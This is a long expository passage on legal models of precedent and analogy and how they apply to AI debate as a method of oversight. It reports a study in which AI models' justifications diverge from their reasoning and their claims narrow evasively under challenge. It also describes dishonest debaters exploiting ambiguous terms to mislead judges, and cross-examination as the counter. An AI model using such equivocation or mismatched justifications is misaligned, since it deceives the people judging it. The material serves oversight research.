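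### Missing facts and matters of degree

Both models compare lists of factors, and real lists are incomplete. In *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) define when a precedent forces a decision if some factors of the current case may be unknown. The precedent does not force a decision if nobody knows whether a factor that helped its winner applies now. It can still force one when the unknown factor is a new one for the other side, though the decision may no longer be forced if that factor turns out to apply.

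In the hospital debate, the billing job had a backup. If the record of that job lists the backup as a factor, the billing job cannot force approval of the appointments job until someone establishes that the appointments job has a backup too. This holds even if the second debater never mentions the backup. But a new danger, such as a fault in how the script handles appointments, would not block approval until someone raised it.

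It also matters why a factor is missing. CATO has a separate factor for plaintiffs who took no security measures (F19), which favours the defendant. Prakken's six-factor example leaves it out. If we put it back, and the deceived plaintiff who told outsiders took no measures, the court may distinguish c1 because the c1 plaintiff did not have that weakness. This holds even if c1's stated reason was deception alone. If the record merely contains nothing about security, c1 still forces a decision for the plaintiff.

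Modelers cannot simply add an opposite for every factor. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) reports that CATO's builders created F19 because judges had said that a lack of security measures positively helped the defendant. They found no judge who had said that keeping quiet positively helped the plaintiff, so CATO has no factor for a plaintiff who told nobody. The absence of the usual disclosure factor (F10) can also mean that the plaintiff told nobody, that the disclosures were too few to matter, or that the plaintiff disclosed the secret in a public forum, which is a different and stronger factor for the defendant.

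The result model extends easily to dimensions, such as the number of disclosures. A precedent forces the same decision if the current case is at least as favourable to the precedent's winner on every dimension. Suppose a court held that a taxpayer who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there had moved their tax residence. Another taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% there. The precedent does not force the same decision, because the stay was shorter.

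The reason model is harder to extend. Horty's first attempt gave the same answers as the result model, and *Modifying the reason model* (2020) proposes a repair. One difficulty is that a value such as 24 months often doesn't clearly count for or against a change of tax residence. Prakken avoids the question by requiring only that we know which side benefits as the value rises or falls. A longer stay helps the claim that residence has moved, even if we can't say which side 24 months favors by itself. If the first court had ruled that 12 months was enough for someone earning 60% abroad, that ruling would force the same outcome for the second taxpayer, who exceeds both figures.

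Bench-Capon and Atkinson would deal with degrees earlier, when someone ascribes factors to the case. A dimension can have a neutral range, in which the facts matter but favour neither side. In *Emery v Marcan*, for example, the court thought that showing drawings to a few outsiders for a particular purpose did not necessarily destroy secrecy. On their view, some precedents govern which factors a case has, and others govern which factors outweigh which. This keeps the weighing simple, but it moves much of the dispute to ascribing factors, where the tests for a forced decision don't help.

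### Precedents that conflict

Proposition 1 assumes a consistent case base, but courts do contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives a small example. In Case 1, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, even though the product was reverse-engineerable and the plaintiff had told outsiders. In Case 2, the plaintiff had taken security measures, told nobody and been deceived, but lost because the product was reverse-engineerable. The plaintiff in Case 2 had the stronger claim, so the two decisions conflict. In a new case, the plaintiff took security measures, was deceived and told outsiders, and the product is reverse-engineerable. Under the result model, Case 1 forces a decision for this plaintiff and Case 2 forces one for the defendant.

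The original definition works less well in the reason model. No new decision can make an inconsistent case base consistent, so the definition requires courts to decide every case for both sides, even when the conflicting precedents are irrelevant to the dispute. Horty suggested requiring only that a court introduce no new inconsistency. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, proves that under this requirement a court always has at least one permitted decision and never has contradictory obligations.

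To apply the requirement, a court looks for two kinds of precedent. A defeater is a precedent for the other side that the proposed decision would contradict. A supporter is a precedent for the same side from which the proposed decision follows a fortiori, because the precedent's reason is part of the proposed reason and the precedent contained every opposing factor in the current case. The court may not make a decision that has a defeater and no supporter. In the three trade-secret cases, a decision for either side has one of each, so the court may decide for either side.

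Canavotto also gives an example in which conflicting precedents do force a decision. Mr A and Mrs B each asked to move their tax residence after only one month abroad, where both had permanent jobs. Mr A lost because the stay was so short. Mrs B, who had also opened a foreign bank account, won because of the job. These rulings rank the short stay and the job in opposite orders. Mr C also has a permanent job after one month abroad, but he still owns a house at home. Mr A's case is a defeater for any decision in Mr C's favour, and Mrs B's case cannot support one because she owned no house at home. The court must therefore decide against Mr C.

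This check also takes little computation. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons built from CATO's 26 factors would take about 67 million comparisons. Canavotto's method needs at most two for each precedent, or 368 for the 184 trade-secret cases used to test the prediction programs. If several decisions are permitted but each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring one that has fewer defeaters than its rival and at least as many supporters.

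Courts usually resolve conflicts between precedents by looking at which court decided each case and when. Di Florio and colleagues build this into a logic based on the courts of England and Wales. They exclude precedents from courts that cannot bind the present one, and precedents that a court with the power to do so has overruled. Among the rest, the more recent decision of the higher court generally prevails. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds that a decision made in ignorance of a binding precedent can be discarded, though not by a lower court.

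These rules settle only which decision has practical authority. A recent decision may deserve more trust because its makers had better evidence, but someone would have to show that they did.

### Why most decisions remain open

Even a large and consistent case base may force the decision in very few new cases. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million possible cases, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) observes that with so many, a court can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes a precedent it does not want to follow. The reason model reduces this problem but does not remove it.

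Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose applying precedents to one issue at a time. The bribe in *Motorola* bears on how the defendant got the information, so a court should not be able to use it to avoid following *Eaton* on whether the information was secret. Dividing cases by issue greatly reduces the number of factor combinations. An issue with two factors has only four possible descriptions, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* estimates that fewer than 150 well-chosen precedents could settle every issue in CATO's domain, even under the result model. The method requires prior agreement on the issues and which factors belong to each. In law, earlier decisions often supply that structure.

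Another proposal lets precedents bind through the broader concerns that specific facts fall under in a factor hierarchy. Prakken and van Woerkom give the example of two parents, Jo and Jack, who have agreed to follow each other's decisions. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and Jo let him have ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. If the parents compare only the specific facts, Jack can refuse Emma ice cream because she did not fold her clothes. If they record that both children tidied their rooms, Jack must follow Jo's decision and give Emma ice cream.

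Bench-Capon objects that interrupting a teacher may be worse than being inattentive, and that Jack should be able to say so. He argues in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* that broader concerns should help explain decisions but not constrain them. He cites Canavotto and Horty's finding that moving to the broader level forces some decisions that were previously open and opens others that were previously forced.

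Prakken and van Woerkom reply that the parents can treat behaviour at school as a dimension. Jo's decision shows that inattentiveness is not bad enough to justify refusing a child ice cream, but it leaves open whether interrupting a teacher is, so Jack may refuse. If Emma had only been inattentive, he would have to say yes, provided making a bed tidies a room at least as much as folding clothes does.

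This answers the objection, but someone still has to judge which behaviour is worse. Prakken and van Woerkom point out that even specific factors describe the facts at a chosen level of generality, so using only those does not avoid such choices either. Jo's decision constrains Jack more if she records that Max tidied his room than if she records that he folded his clothes.

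## What makes a similarity relevant, and an analogy bad

After recording that Max tidied his room, Jo can use the formal models to work out what Jack must do, but not whether tidiness was the right thing to record. An AI debate may have no agreed list of factors, and a debater who is free to choose the features can make almost any two cases look alike.

### Questions that test an analogy

In 2008 Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published a catalogue of argument schemes, which are common patterns of defeasible argument, such as relying on an expert or warning of bad consequences. Each scheme comes with critical questions. A speaker who cannot answer them has not given a good enough reason for the conclusion. One version of their scheme for analogy has three premises:

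- Case 1 is similar to case 2.
- The similarity is relevant to whether some proposition A holds.
- A is true in case 1.

The speaker concludes that A is true in case 2. An opponent can ask whether A is true in case 1 and whether the two cases are alike in the way the speaker says. The opponent can also ask whether the cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison, and whether A is false in some third case that also resembles case 1. Lawyers raise such questions when they distinguish a precedent or cite a counterexample.

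These questions could have helped the judge in the hospital debate, where nobody asked how the two jobs differed. But the scheme requires the similarity to be relevant without specifying what makes it relevant, so a debater can simply insist that it is.

### A rule and a reason for it

Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, argues that a good analogy depends on what he calls an analogy-warranting rule, which links the features the cases share to the conclusion. It also needs what he calls an analogy-warranting rationale, which gives a reason to accept the rule by explaining why the link holds or should hold.

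Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings*, retells one of Brewer's examples, in which a thief stole a passenger's belongings from a steamboat cabin. A cabin is like a hotel room, and innkeepers had to pay for thefts from guests even if they were not at fault. It is also like a railway sleeping car, and railways did not have to pay. Resemblance alone can't settle the matter. On Brewer's account, a court in this position guesses at a rule that would sort the earlier cases correctly. It then compares the rule with the reasons for it and with the results it would give, and revises whichever it trusts least. (The court in this case treated the steamboat as an inn.)

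The same method can show that an apparent analogy fails. In *Mills v. Wyman*, a father promised to repay a stranger who had cared for his gravely ill son, then broke the promise. Courts generally refused to enforce a promise made in return for something already done. But some earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise binding, and the father plainly had one. Chief Judge Parker noticed that all of those earlier promises concerned a debt that had once been legally binding and that the law had since cancelled, for example through bankruptcy, whereas the father had never owed such a debt.

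Let *F* mean that someone is morally obliged to keep a promise, *G* that the promise revives a cancelled legal debt, and *H* that a court can enforce it. The earlier judges' rule seemed to be that *F* is enough for *H*. Parker replaced it with the rule that *F* and *G* together are enough for *H*, which preserves the earlier results and leaves the stranger without a remedy. Brewer calls this a disanalogy-warranting rule. It also needs a rationale, to exclude arbitrary conditions such as brown hair in the gym example.

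Guessing at a rule takes imagination, and Brewer admits that reasonable people will guess differently. But the rule must lead to the conclusion, and there must be a plausible reason for the way it sorts cases.

### Purposes and values

In law, a rationale often comes from the purpose a rule serves. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued in 1993 that programs that reason with cases needed to represent these purposes. Their work led to the idea that a factor favours one side because deciding for that side, when the factor is present, promotes some social value (summarised by Prakken, Wyner and colleagues in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, 2013).

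The standard example is *Pierson v. Post*. Post had cornered a fox he was hunting when Pierson killed it. Post sued and lost, because a hunter doesn't own a wild animal until he seizes or mortally wounds it. Livingston dissented, arguing that the law should encourage people to destroy vermin such as foxes. If that is the law's purpose, being certain to catch a fox is a lot like catching it, but the two are quite different if the purpose is to give hunters a test of ownership that is hard to dispute.

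In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor used this idea to extend precedents to new combinations of factors. Suppose the hospital once rejected a faster way of moving its records because nobody could have restored them if the move failed. That decision ranks being able to recover records above saving time. It therefore counts against a plan to save time by switching off the log that engineers use to restore records, even though the earlier decision didn't involve a log. Under the result model, the hospital could decide either way.

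Values help less when the question is what will happen. Whether a script will delete records does not depend on what the hospital wants, so the rationale has to describe causes. Brewer imagines a chicken that has been fed after a bell on 500 days in a row and expects the same on day 501. The chicken has plenty of evidence for its rule but doesn't know why the rule holds, so it can't tell which changes would matter.

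### Arguments that attack other arguments

Prakken and colleagues use ASPIC+, a general framework for arguments with defeasible steps, to turn comparisons between cases into rules for building and attacking arguments. An opponent can undermine an argument by attacking a premise, rebut it by arguing for the opposite conclusion, or undercut it by arguing that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. An argument stands if every argument that defeats it is itself defeated by one that stands.

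Their account of citing a precedent has two main steps. If the plaintiff won the precedent, we may first presume that the factors favoring the plaintiff in both cases outweigh the factors favoring the defendant in both. From that, we may presume that the plaintiff should win the current case.

The current case is Tony Mason's dispute over Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason cites *Bryce*, in which a software company showed its methods to a potential customer, who then copied them.

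| Factor | Favours | *Mason* (current case) | *Bryce* (plaintiff won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| F4: defendant agreed not to disclose it | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| F15: plaintiff's product was unique | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| F16: anyone could learn the information by taking the product apart | Defendant | Yes | No |
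| F18: the two products were identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |

Mason argues that F6 and F21 outweighed F1 in *Bryce*, so they should do so again. The distillery can undercut this argument with three differences between the cases. Anyone could work out Mason's recipe from the drink (F16), which was not true of Bryce's information. *Bryce* also involved a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and identical products (F18), either of which may have decided the case.

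Mason can answer two of these points. His tavern was the only one making the drink, which suggests that the recipe was not widely available, so F15 cancels F16. His security measures can substitute for the missing agreement because both show an effort to keep the information secret. But he has nothing to substitute for identical products, so his argument fails.

This result depends on one entry in the table. Desai and Ashley list identical products (F18) as a factor in Mason's favour, and if we add it to his case, he can answer every distinction and wins the exchange. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have left F18 out because it was too obvious to mention.

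An AI debate could treat undercutters the same way. A person may keep an argument they find stronger than its rebuttal, but that preference does not protect it from an undercutter. If a debater objected that an analogy lacked backup, the judge could not dismiss the objection as minor, because only an answer from the first debater would remove it. The judge could also ignore any extra strengths a debater lists after answering every distinction, a move that Prakken and colleagues consider rhetorical. But trivial differences would also block an analogy until someone dealt with them, so a debater could waste the other's time by raising dozens.

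### Is there a rule behind every analogy?

If an analogy always rests on a rule, a judge can reasonably ask to hear it. Legal theorists disagree about whether it does.

Alexander thinks a court can justify a decision only by moral reasoning or by applying a rule that has authority over it. He imagines a zoologist who inherits a list that classes flounders, mackerel, whales and porpoises as fish, and elephants, bats, kangaroos and pigs as mammals. The zoologist must accept the list and decide where a seal belongs. A seal is like a porpoise in some ways and like a bat in others, and only the correct principle of classification could show which similarities matter. The zoologist can't use that principle because it conflicts with the mistakes in the list. Courts that reason by analogy have the same problem, because some of the decisions they must accept are wrong.

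A speaker at ArgLab, a philosophy research group in Lisbon, raised a simpler objection to accounts like Brewer's. Once we have stated the rule, we can apply it directly to the new case, so the old case seems to add nothing.

Alexander reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends analogy on practical grounds. English courts let a finder keep banknotes from a shop floor but gave gold rings from the bottom of a pool to the landowner. People with very different theories of justice can agree that a brooch found in a window frame is more like the banknotes, because they need only a modest reason and not a shared theory of property. Alexander replies that Sunstein never explains how we recognise the likeness.

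The best argument for analogy is that we sometimes need it to work out what a rule means. *Reasoning with Legal Cases* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2019) discusses an example from the philosopher Katharina Stevens. In *Dillon v. Legg*, a California court let a mother seek damages for the distress of seeing her child die in a road accident, and said that courts should consider how closely the plaintiff and victim were related. Suppose the witness had been the child's kindergarten teacher. Like a mother, she may love the child because she has cared for it, but she looks after many children, and only for a while. The nurse who raised Juliet in Shakespeare's play would have a stronger claim. The rule leaves open whether either woman counts, and we work out what sort of closeness matters by comparing them with a mother.

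Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that analogy is essential when no existing rule settles a case. A court may need it to decide which features of the case are relevant, or where on a scale a feature starts to favour one side. These analogies compare people and objects, not lists of factors. In 2019, Atkinson and Bench-Capon thought it infeasible to give a program enough common sense to make such comparisons in new cases. Language models now make them easily, but checking them is harder.

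Some of the disagreement is about words. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, points out that some writers count only exceptionless rules as rules, while others also count rules with exceptions, such as those in Horty's reason model. A defender of analogy can agree that we could write down a rule afterwards and still deny that anyone had it beforehand. Schauer, in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, distinguishes analogy from following precedent. Someone who draws an analogy picks a helpful case from several candidates, while a court has no such choice about a binding precedent.

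A debate judge who wants a correct answer to a factual question is not bound in this way and can say that the list was wrong about porpoises. Alexander's main objection is therefore much weaker here. The old case isn't redundant either, because it is evidence that the rule is true.

The judge should therefore ask for the rule and the reason behind it. In the hospital debate, the first debater might answer that a script that has safely moved one set of records will safely move another of the same size, because losses come from faults in the script or from overloading it. The second debater can then ask whether the billing job lost nothing because the script worked, or because engineers restored the missing records from the backup. That question is hard to see while the debaters are only saying that the jobs are similar.

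Asking for the rule also protects against a danger in Stevens's account. She sees a strength in how analogies lead people "to restructure their understanding of the analogs" so that the cases look more alike. This may help a court find the best reading of a precedent, but a dishonest debater would want the same effect. In Stevens (2016), the court first reads the analogy charitably and then tests it with critical questions, and a debate judge should not skip the second step.

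But the judge shouldn't insist on a rule without exceptions. People often notice a good comparison before they can explain it, and few useful rules about software or medicine hold in every case. A debater can also invent a rule to fit the comparison, so the judge needs the reason as well. We would need experiments to find out whether judges decide more accurately when they ask for both.

### Five kinds of bad analogy

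These accounts suggest five ways an analogy can be bad. In each example below, a debater cites the billing job as a reason to approve the appointments job.

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked distinction | The billing job had a backup and the appointments job has none. | Check that everything that helped the earlier job succeed is present now, and look for new dangers. |
| Omitted counterexample | The agent used the same script on the pharmacy records, a job of the same size, and lost 400 of them. | Look for a case that shares at least as much with the current one and turned out differently. |
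| Unsupported factor | The debater says that engineers "tested" the script on appointments, but they tried it on three made-up records. | Ask what happened, and what would have to happen for the word to apply. |
| Irrelevant similarity | The same department owns both databases. | Ask how the shared feature affects the result, then imagine the case without it and see whether the argument is any weaker. |
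| Convenient description | The debater calls both jobs "routine transfers", but one moved closed accounts and the other moves appointments that staff are still changing. | Describe both jobs more specifically, and see whether the broad description also fits jobs that failed. |

The 2013 formalisation defines attacks for three of these faults. An opponent can undercut an analogy that overlooks a distinction, rebut one that omits a counterexample, and undermine one that relies on an unsupported factor. The first two attacks still require the opponent to know about the backup or the pharmacy job.

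Unsupported factors are easier to catch if someone has written down when each factor applies. CATO's builders did this, specifying that the factor for information competitors already knew does not apply if they learned it only from the plaintiff, because a separate factor covers the plaintiff's own disclosures. The hospital could likewise decide in advance that "tested" means run on a full copy of the real records. Such definitions will not cover every dispute. In *Pierson*, the parties agreed that Post had nearly caught the fox but argued about whether that was enough.

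Irrelevant similarities and convenient descriptions are harder to handle, because the formalisation takes the list of factors and the hierarchy above it as given. A convenient description may also be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The product was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use and a thing that could cause injury if its maker was careless. Each description would make the manufacturer liable for a different range of products.

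A judge can use the reason for a rule to choose between true descriptions of a case. In *California v. Carney*, police searched a motor home in a San Diego car park without a warrant and found marijuana. American courts allow such searches of cars but not usually of homes, and the motor home had an engine, a bed and a refrigerator. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the majority of the Supreme Court treated it as a vehicle. People expect less privacy in vehicles because the state regulates them heavily on public roads, and this one was parked where an observer would think it was in use as a vehicle. The dissenting judge thought that people expect about as much privacy in a motor home parked off the highway as in a house. Each side had to connect its description to the reason for the rule. A debater who calls two jobs "routine" should have to do the same, and should accept the description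 when it also fits a job that failed.

### Nine models answer critical questions

Researchers have also used critical questions to test how well AI models defend their own arguments. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly correct answer. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The test had four stages:

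1. The model gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers separated the reasoning it produced beforehand from the justification it presented to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argument scheme in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored the answers.

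The scores use criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier, who holds that the premises of a good argument are reasonable to believe (acceptability), relevant to the conclusion (relevance) and together adequate grounds for it (sufficiency). The scoring models applied these criteria to each answer and then rated the whole defence on each criterion, giving 0 if it failed, 0.5 if it met the criterion partly and 1 if it met it fully. For the whole defence, sufficiency meant how adequately it dealt with the questions.

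Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two scorers would give 7,200 sets of scores, which Henselmans and colleagues call cells. They left out 400 because GPT-5.4's reasoning is encrypted and lost 22 to refusals and formatting errors, leaving 6,778. The two scorers agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and a person settled the other cases.

About 18% of the cells contained a failure. Every model failed relevance less than 0.5% of the time, and most failures were on grounds and sufficiency. Two models produced about two thirds of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 54.8% of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the other seven ranged from 1% to 12.8%. Llama's result is partly an artefact, because it often didn't follow the required answer format. Claude was scoring its own work, but GPT-5.4 failed Claude on sufficiency about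 as often as Claude did.

Average scores ran from 0.71 to 0.89, and Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models can defend their reasoning. That seems slightly generous, because nearly perfect scores for relevance raise the averages, while most models scored only a little above 0.5 on sufficiency. Their replies were usually relevant but often did not fully answer the challenge, and a debate judge might easily mistake a relevant reply for a sufficient one.

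The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones but used more hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", about 1.3 per hundred words compared with 0.9 in the rest.

Each model's justification also used a different scheme from its reasoning in at least 20% of dilemmas, and Llama's did in 42%. This comparison leaves out GPT-5.4. The most common scheme, which weighs actions against values, fell from about 72% of the reasoning texts to 67% of the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models switch to whatever is easiest to defend in a short answer. If so, a judge who questions only the justification may be testing an argument that played little part in the decision. But one model assigned all the labels, so some mismatches could be labelling errors.

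The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most 0.04 on the overall scale for any criterion. This may be because a model had both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending that. The study also provides little evidence about analogies in particular, because argument from analogy, one of the thirteen schemes listed, is not among the eight that appeared at least ten times.

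The scorers also rated commitment stability, which is whether a model holds a steady position from one answer to the next. Henselmans and colleagues report this rating separately and leave it out of the quality and failure scores. A low rating may mean that the model changed its position for a good reason, and Walton's view of ethical argument allows this when someone raises a new consideration. A score that rewarded stability would favour models that keep their position even then. Walton and Erik Krabbe had also observed that a dialogue becomes pointless if a speaker keeps avoiding commitment or never gives way.

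Models rarely contradicted themselves outright. Much more often, they qualified a claim after a challenge without withdrawing it. The scorers gave the lowest stability rating, for contradicting or abandoning the original argument, to 144 defences, all of which also failed on sufficiency. These defences account for only 12.4% of the failures on grounds in individual answers.

Henselmans and colleagues think this looks more like evasion than principled concession, but their scores cannot distinguish the two. They searched for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", and 96.7% of the defences contained none. The scores show that a claim has become narrower, but deciding whether the model was right to narrow it would require taking a view on the dilemma itself.

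## Moved goalposts and legitimate revision

Human debaters also narrow and reinterpret their claims under challenge. In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI staged debates between people who knew some physics, in front of judges who knew less. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but easily mislead. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other argued for a worse answer and was allowed to mislead the judge.

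The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They chose such a demanding target because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge would not have shown.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. This did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the problem. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or called them too vague to answer and asked a new question instead. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also break the problem down misleadingly and then fill in the details with true statements, so the honest debater had to attack that framework instead of explaining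 the physics.

The team then gave the debates more structure. Both debaters stated an answer and its supporting claims at the same time, and then each objected to the other's claims. The debate moved to one disputed claim and repeated the process there, and the judge decided who had won the last and narrowest dispute. This is close to the prime-counting game that Irving and colleagues described, but in ordinary language. The team also considered formal styles of argument and making debaters commit to claims in advance. All of these stricter structures exposed a further problem that they didn't remove, which is that a debater can commit to a sentence and still decide later what it means.

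### One word with two readings

Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater supports the claim by saying there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. The debater has counted 5 twice, but the judge sees only the disputed half, and the list for that half looks right.

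| What "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The ranges overlap, so adding the counts gives the wrong total |
| The upper end only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count should be one |
| The lower end only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count should be two |
| Neither end | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are wrong |

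The argument fails on every reading, but at a different point in each, and the debater can wait to see which point the opponent attacks before choosing a reading.

More generally, a debater uses an ambiguous claim *X* to support a conclusion *Y*. On one reading, *X* is true but *Y* does not follow from it. On the other, *Y* would follow but *X* is false. The debater adopts the first reading when someone challenges *X*, and the second when someone challenges the step from *X* to *Y*. This is very close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker retreats from a bold claim to a modest one that is easier to defend. In the hospital debate, the ambiguous word was "safe". The script may well stop outsiders from reading the records, but that doesn't show that the records will survive the move.

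A single question would settle what "between" means, but the physics debates produced harder cases. In one, an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg then displaces more water, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more, because more of the ice ends up below the waterline. But the ice and air together displaced just as much water before the air escaped, and whether the tub overflows depends only on the total.

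Debaters had about 250 characters to explain a point like this, and judges often failed to follow it. Displacement is fairly easy to understand, so the team expected more trouble with less familiar concepts. They couldn't tell judges to rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because an honest debater working within that limit will inevitably say ambiguous things too.

### Questioning copies of the opponent

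The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater puts questions to separate copies of the opponent. Applied to the primes, it works as follows:

1. The dishonest debater gives the two counts. The system keeps copies of that debater as it was at this point, before any challenge.
2. The honest debater asks the copies whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 and whether it includes 10. The copies cannot communicate with one another, and they don't know which count the honest debater will attack.
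3. If the copies agree, the honest debater attacks whatever is false on that reading and quotes their answer to the judge. In the team's own example, the answer is that the range includes 10 but not 5, so it contains only one prime.
4. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the conflicting answers.

The dishonest debater can choose a convenient reading only if it knows where the attack is coming from, and the saved copies don't know. The questioning happens outside the main exchange, so the judge needs to read only the answers that a debater quotes. On the podcast AXRP, Barnes says that questioning saved copies forces a debater to have a consistent story. She counts it among the things researchers can do with AI systems but not with people.

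A copy might refuse to answer or object that the question is badly framed. The honest debater can then rephrase the question, and can quote the refusal if the opponent later relies on the disputed claim. The team hoped this would be enough but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Cross-examination also expands the set of problems that debate can solve in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems whose correct answers have proofs that a computer could check, although these may be exponentially long.

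Cross-examination helps, for example, when a computation has a huge number of steps and each intermediate state is too large to write out in the debate. A dishonest debater could otherwise describe every state vaguely and fill in the details to suit each challenge. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask copies of the dishonest one for any single digit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, they describe one definite computation, and if its result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. The judge can check that step because it involves only a few digits. If the dishonest debater changes one of those digits at the last moment, the new answer will contradict the copies.

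The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers. Real debaters have limits, and cross-examination helps little against an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Even when cross-examination has established what every word means, the honest debater may still not know which step to attack.

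Other researchers found more weaknesses in the proposal. One doubted that a debater would know what its opponent knows just because they are copies of the same model, since each might focus on its own side of the argument. The reply was that both debaters might share the same internal computation, as if one model answered twice, though this was uncertain.

Another criticism concerned a version the researchers had designed for people but not yet tried. Each side has two members, and one from each side leaves the room. If the remaining member of team A thinks team B has changed a definition, B's absent member returns, reads the notes B had made by that point, and also defines the term. A's absent member then tries to identify which of the two definitions came from B's absent member, and team A wins the debate if the answer is right. But a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that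 expects to lose has a reason to make an accusation.

A commenter who shared this concern suggested using a yes-or-no question and letting team A win only if B's two members answer differently. The commenter admitted that A could ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree about it. Another commenter pointed out that B's members could agree to always say yes. Some questions also have no settled meaning, so two honest copies might give different answers about whether viruses are alive, for example.

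The team also worried about training. Cross-examination rewards a debater for answers that its opponent can't predict but its own copies will match, and there may be no stable way to play such a game.

Honest mistakes are also a problem. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught being inconsistent should lose. But a debater who corrects an error will also contradict its earlier copies, and cross-examination alone doesn't separate this from evasion. Philosophers who study dialogue had already worked out rules for taking a statement back.

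### A record of what each side has said

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed studying fallacies by writing exact rules for a dialogue. As Bench-Capon and colleagues explain, the rules should prohibit each fallacy, so that the rule a speaker breaks helps explain what was wrong. Systems in this tradition usually keep a commitment store for each speaker, a running record of what the speaker has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn.

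A commitment is a public position that the speaker need not believe. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of an accused person who publicly maintains their innocence while knowing they are guilty. Commitments are therefore convenient for AI debate, because we can record a model's statements without finding out what it believes.

The basic rules are much the same throughout the literature:

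- Claiming something adds it to the speaker's store.
- Asking why changes nothing.
- Conceding a statement adds it to the store of the speaker who concedes it.
- Giving a reason adds the reason to the speaker's store.
- Retracting a statement removes it.

Prakken applies these rules to an argument between Paul and Olga about whether Paul's car is safe.

| Move | Paul's store | Olga's store |
|---|---|---|
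| Paul claims that his car is safe. | Safe | Empty |
| Olga asks why. | Safe | Empty |
| Paul says that it has an airbag. | Safe; airbag | Empty |
| Olga concedes the airbag. | Safe; airbag | Airbag |
| Olga claims that the car is not safe. | Safe; airbag | Airbag; not safe |
| Paul asks why not. | Safe; airbag | Airbag; not safe |
| Olga says that newspapers report airbags inflating without cause. | Safe; airbag | Airbag; not safe; reports |
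| Paul concedes that the reports exist. | Safe; airbag; reports | Airbag; not safe; reports |
| Paul says that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. | Safe; airbag; reports; newspapers unreliable | Airbag; not safe; reports |
| Olga says that the car has a very high top speed. | Safe; airbag; reports; newspapers unreliable | Airbag; not safe; reports; high speed |
| Paul retracts his claim that the car is safe. | Airbag; reports; newspapers unreliable | Airbag; not safe; reports; high speed |

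Paul loses because he has given up the claim he set out to defend. If he had switched to arguing that the car was cheap to run, the commitment store would have shown that he was still committed to the claim that it was safe and had not answered Olga's point about speed.

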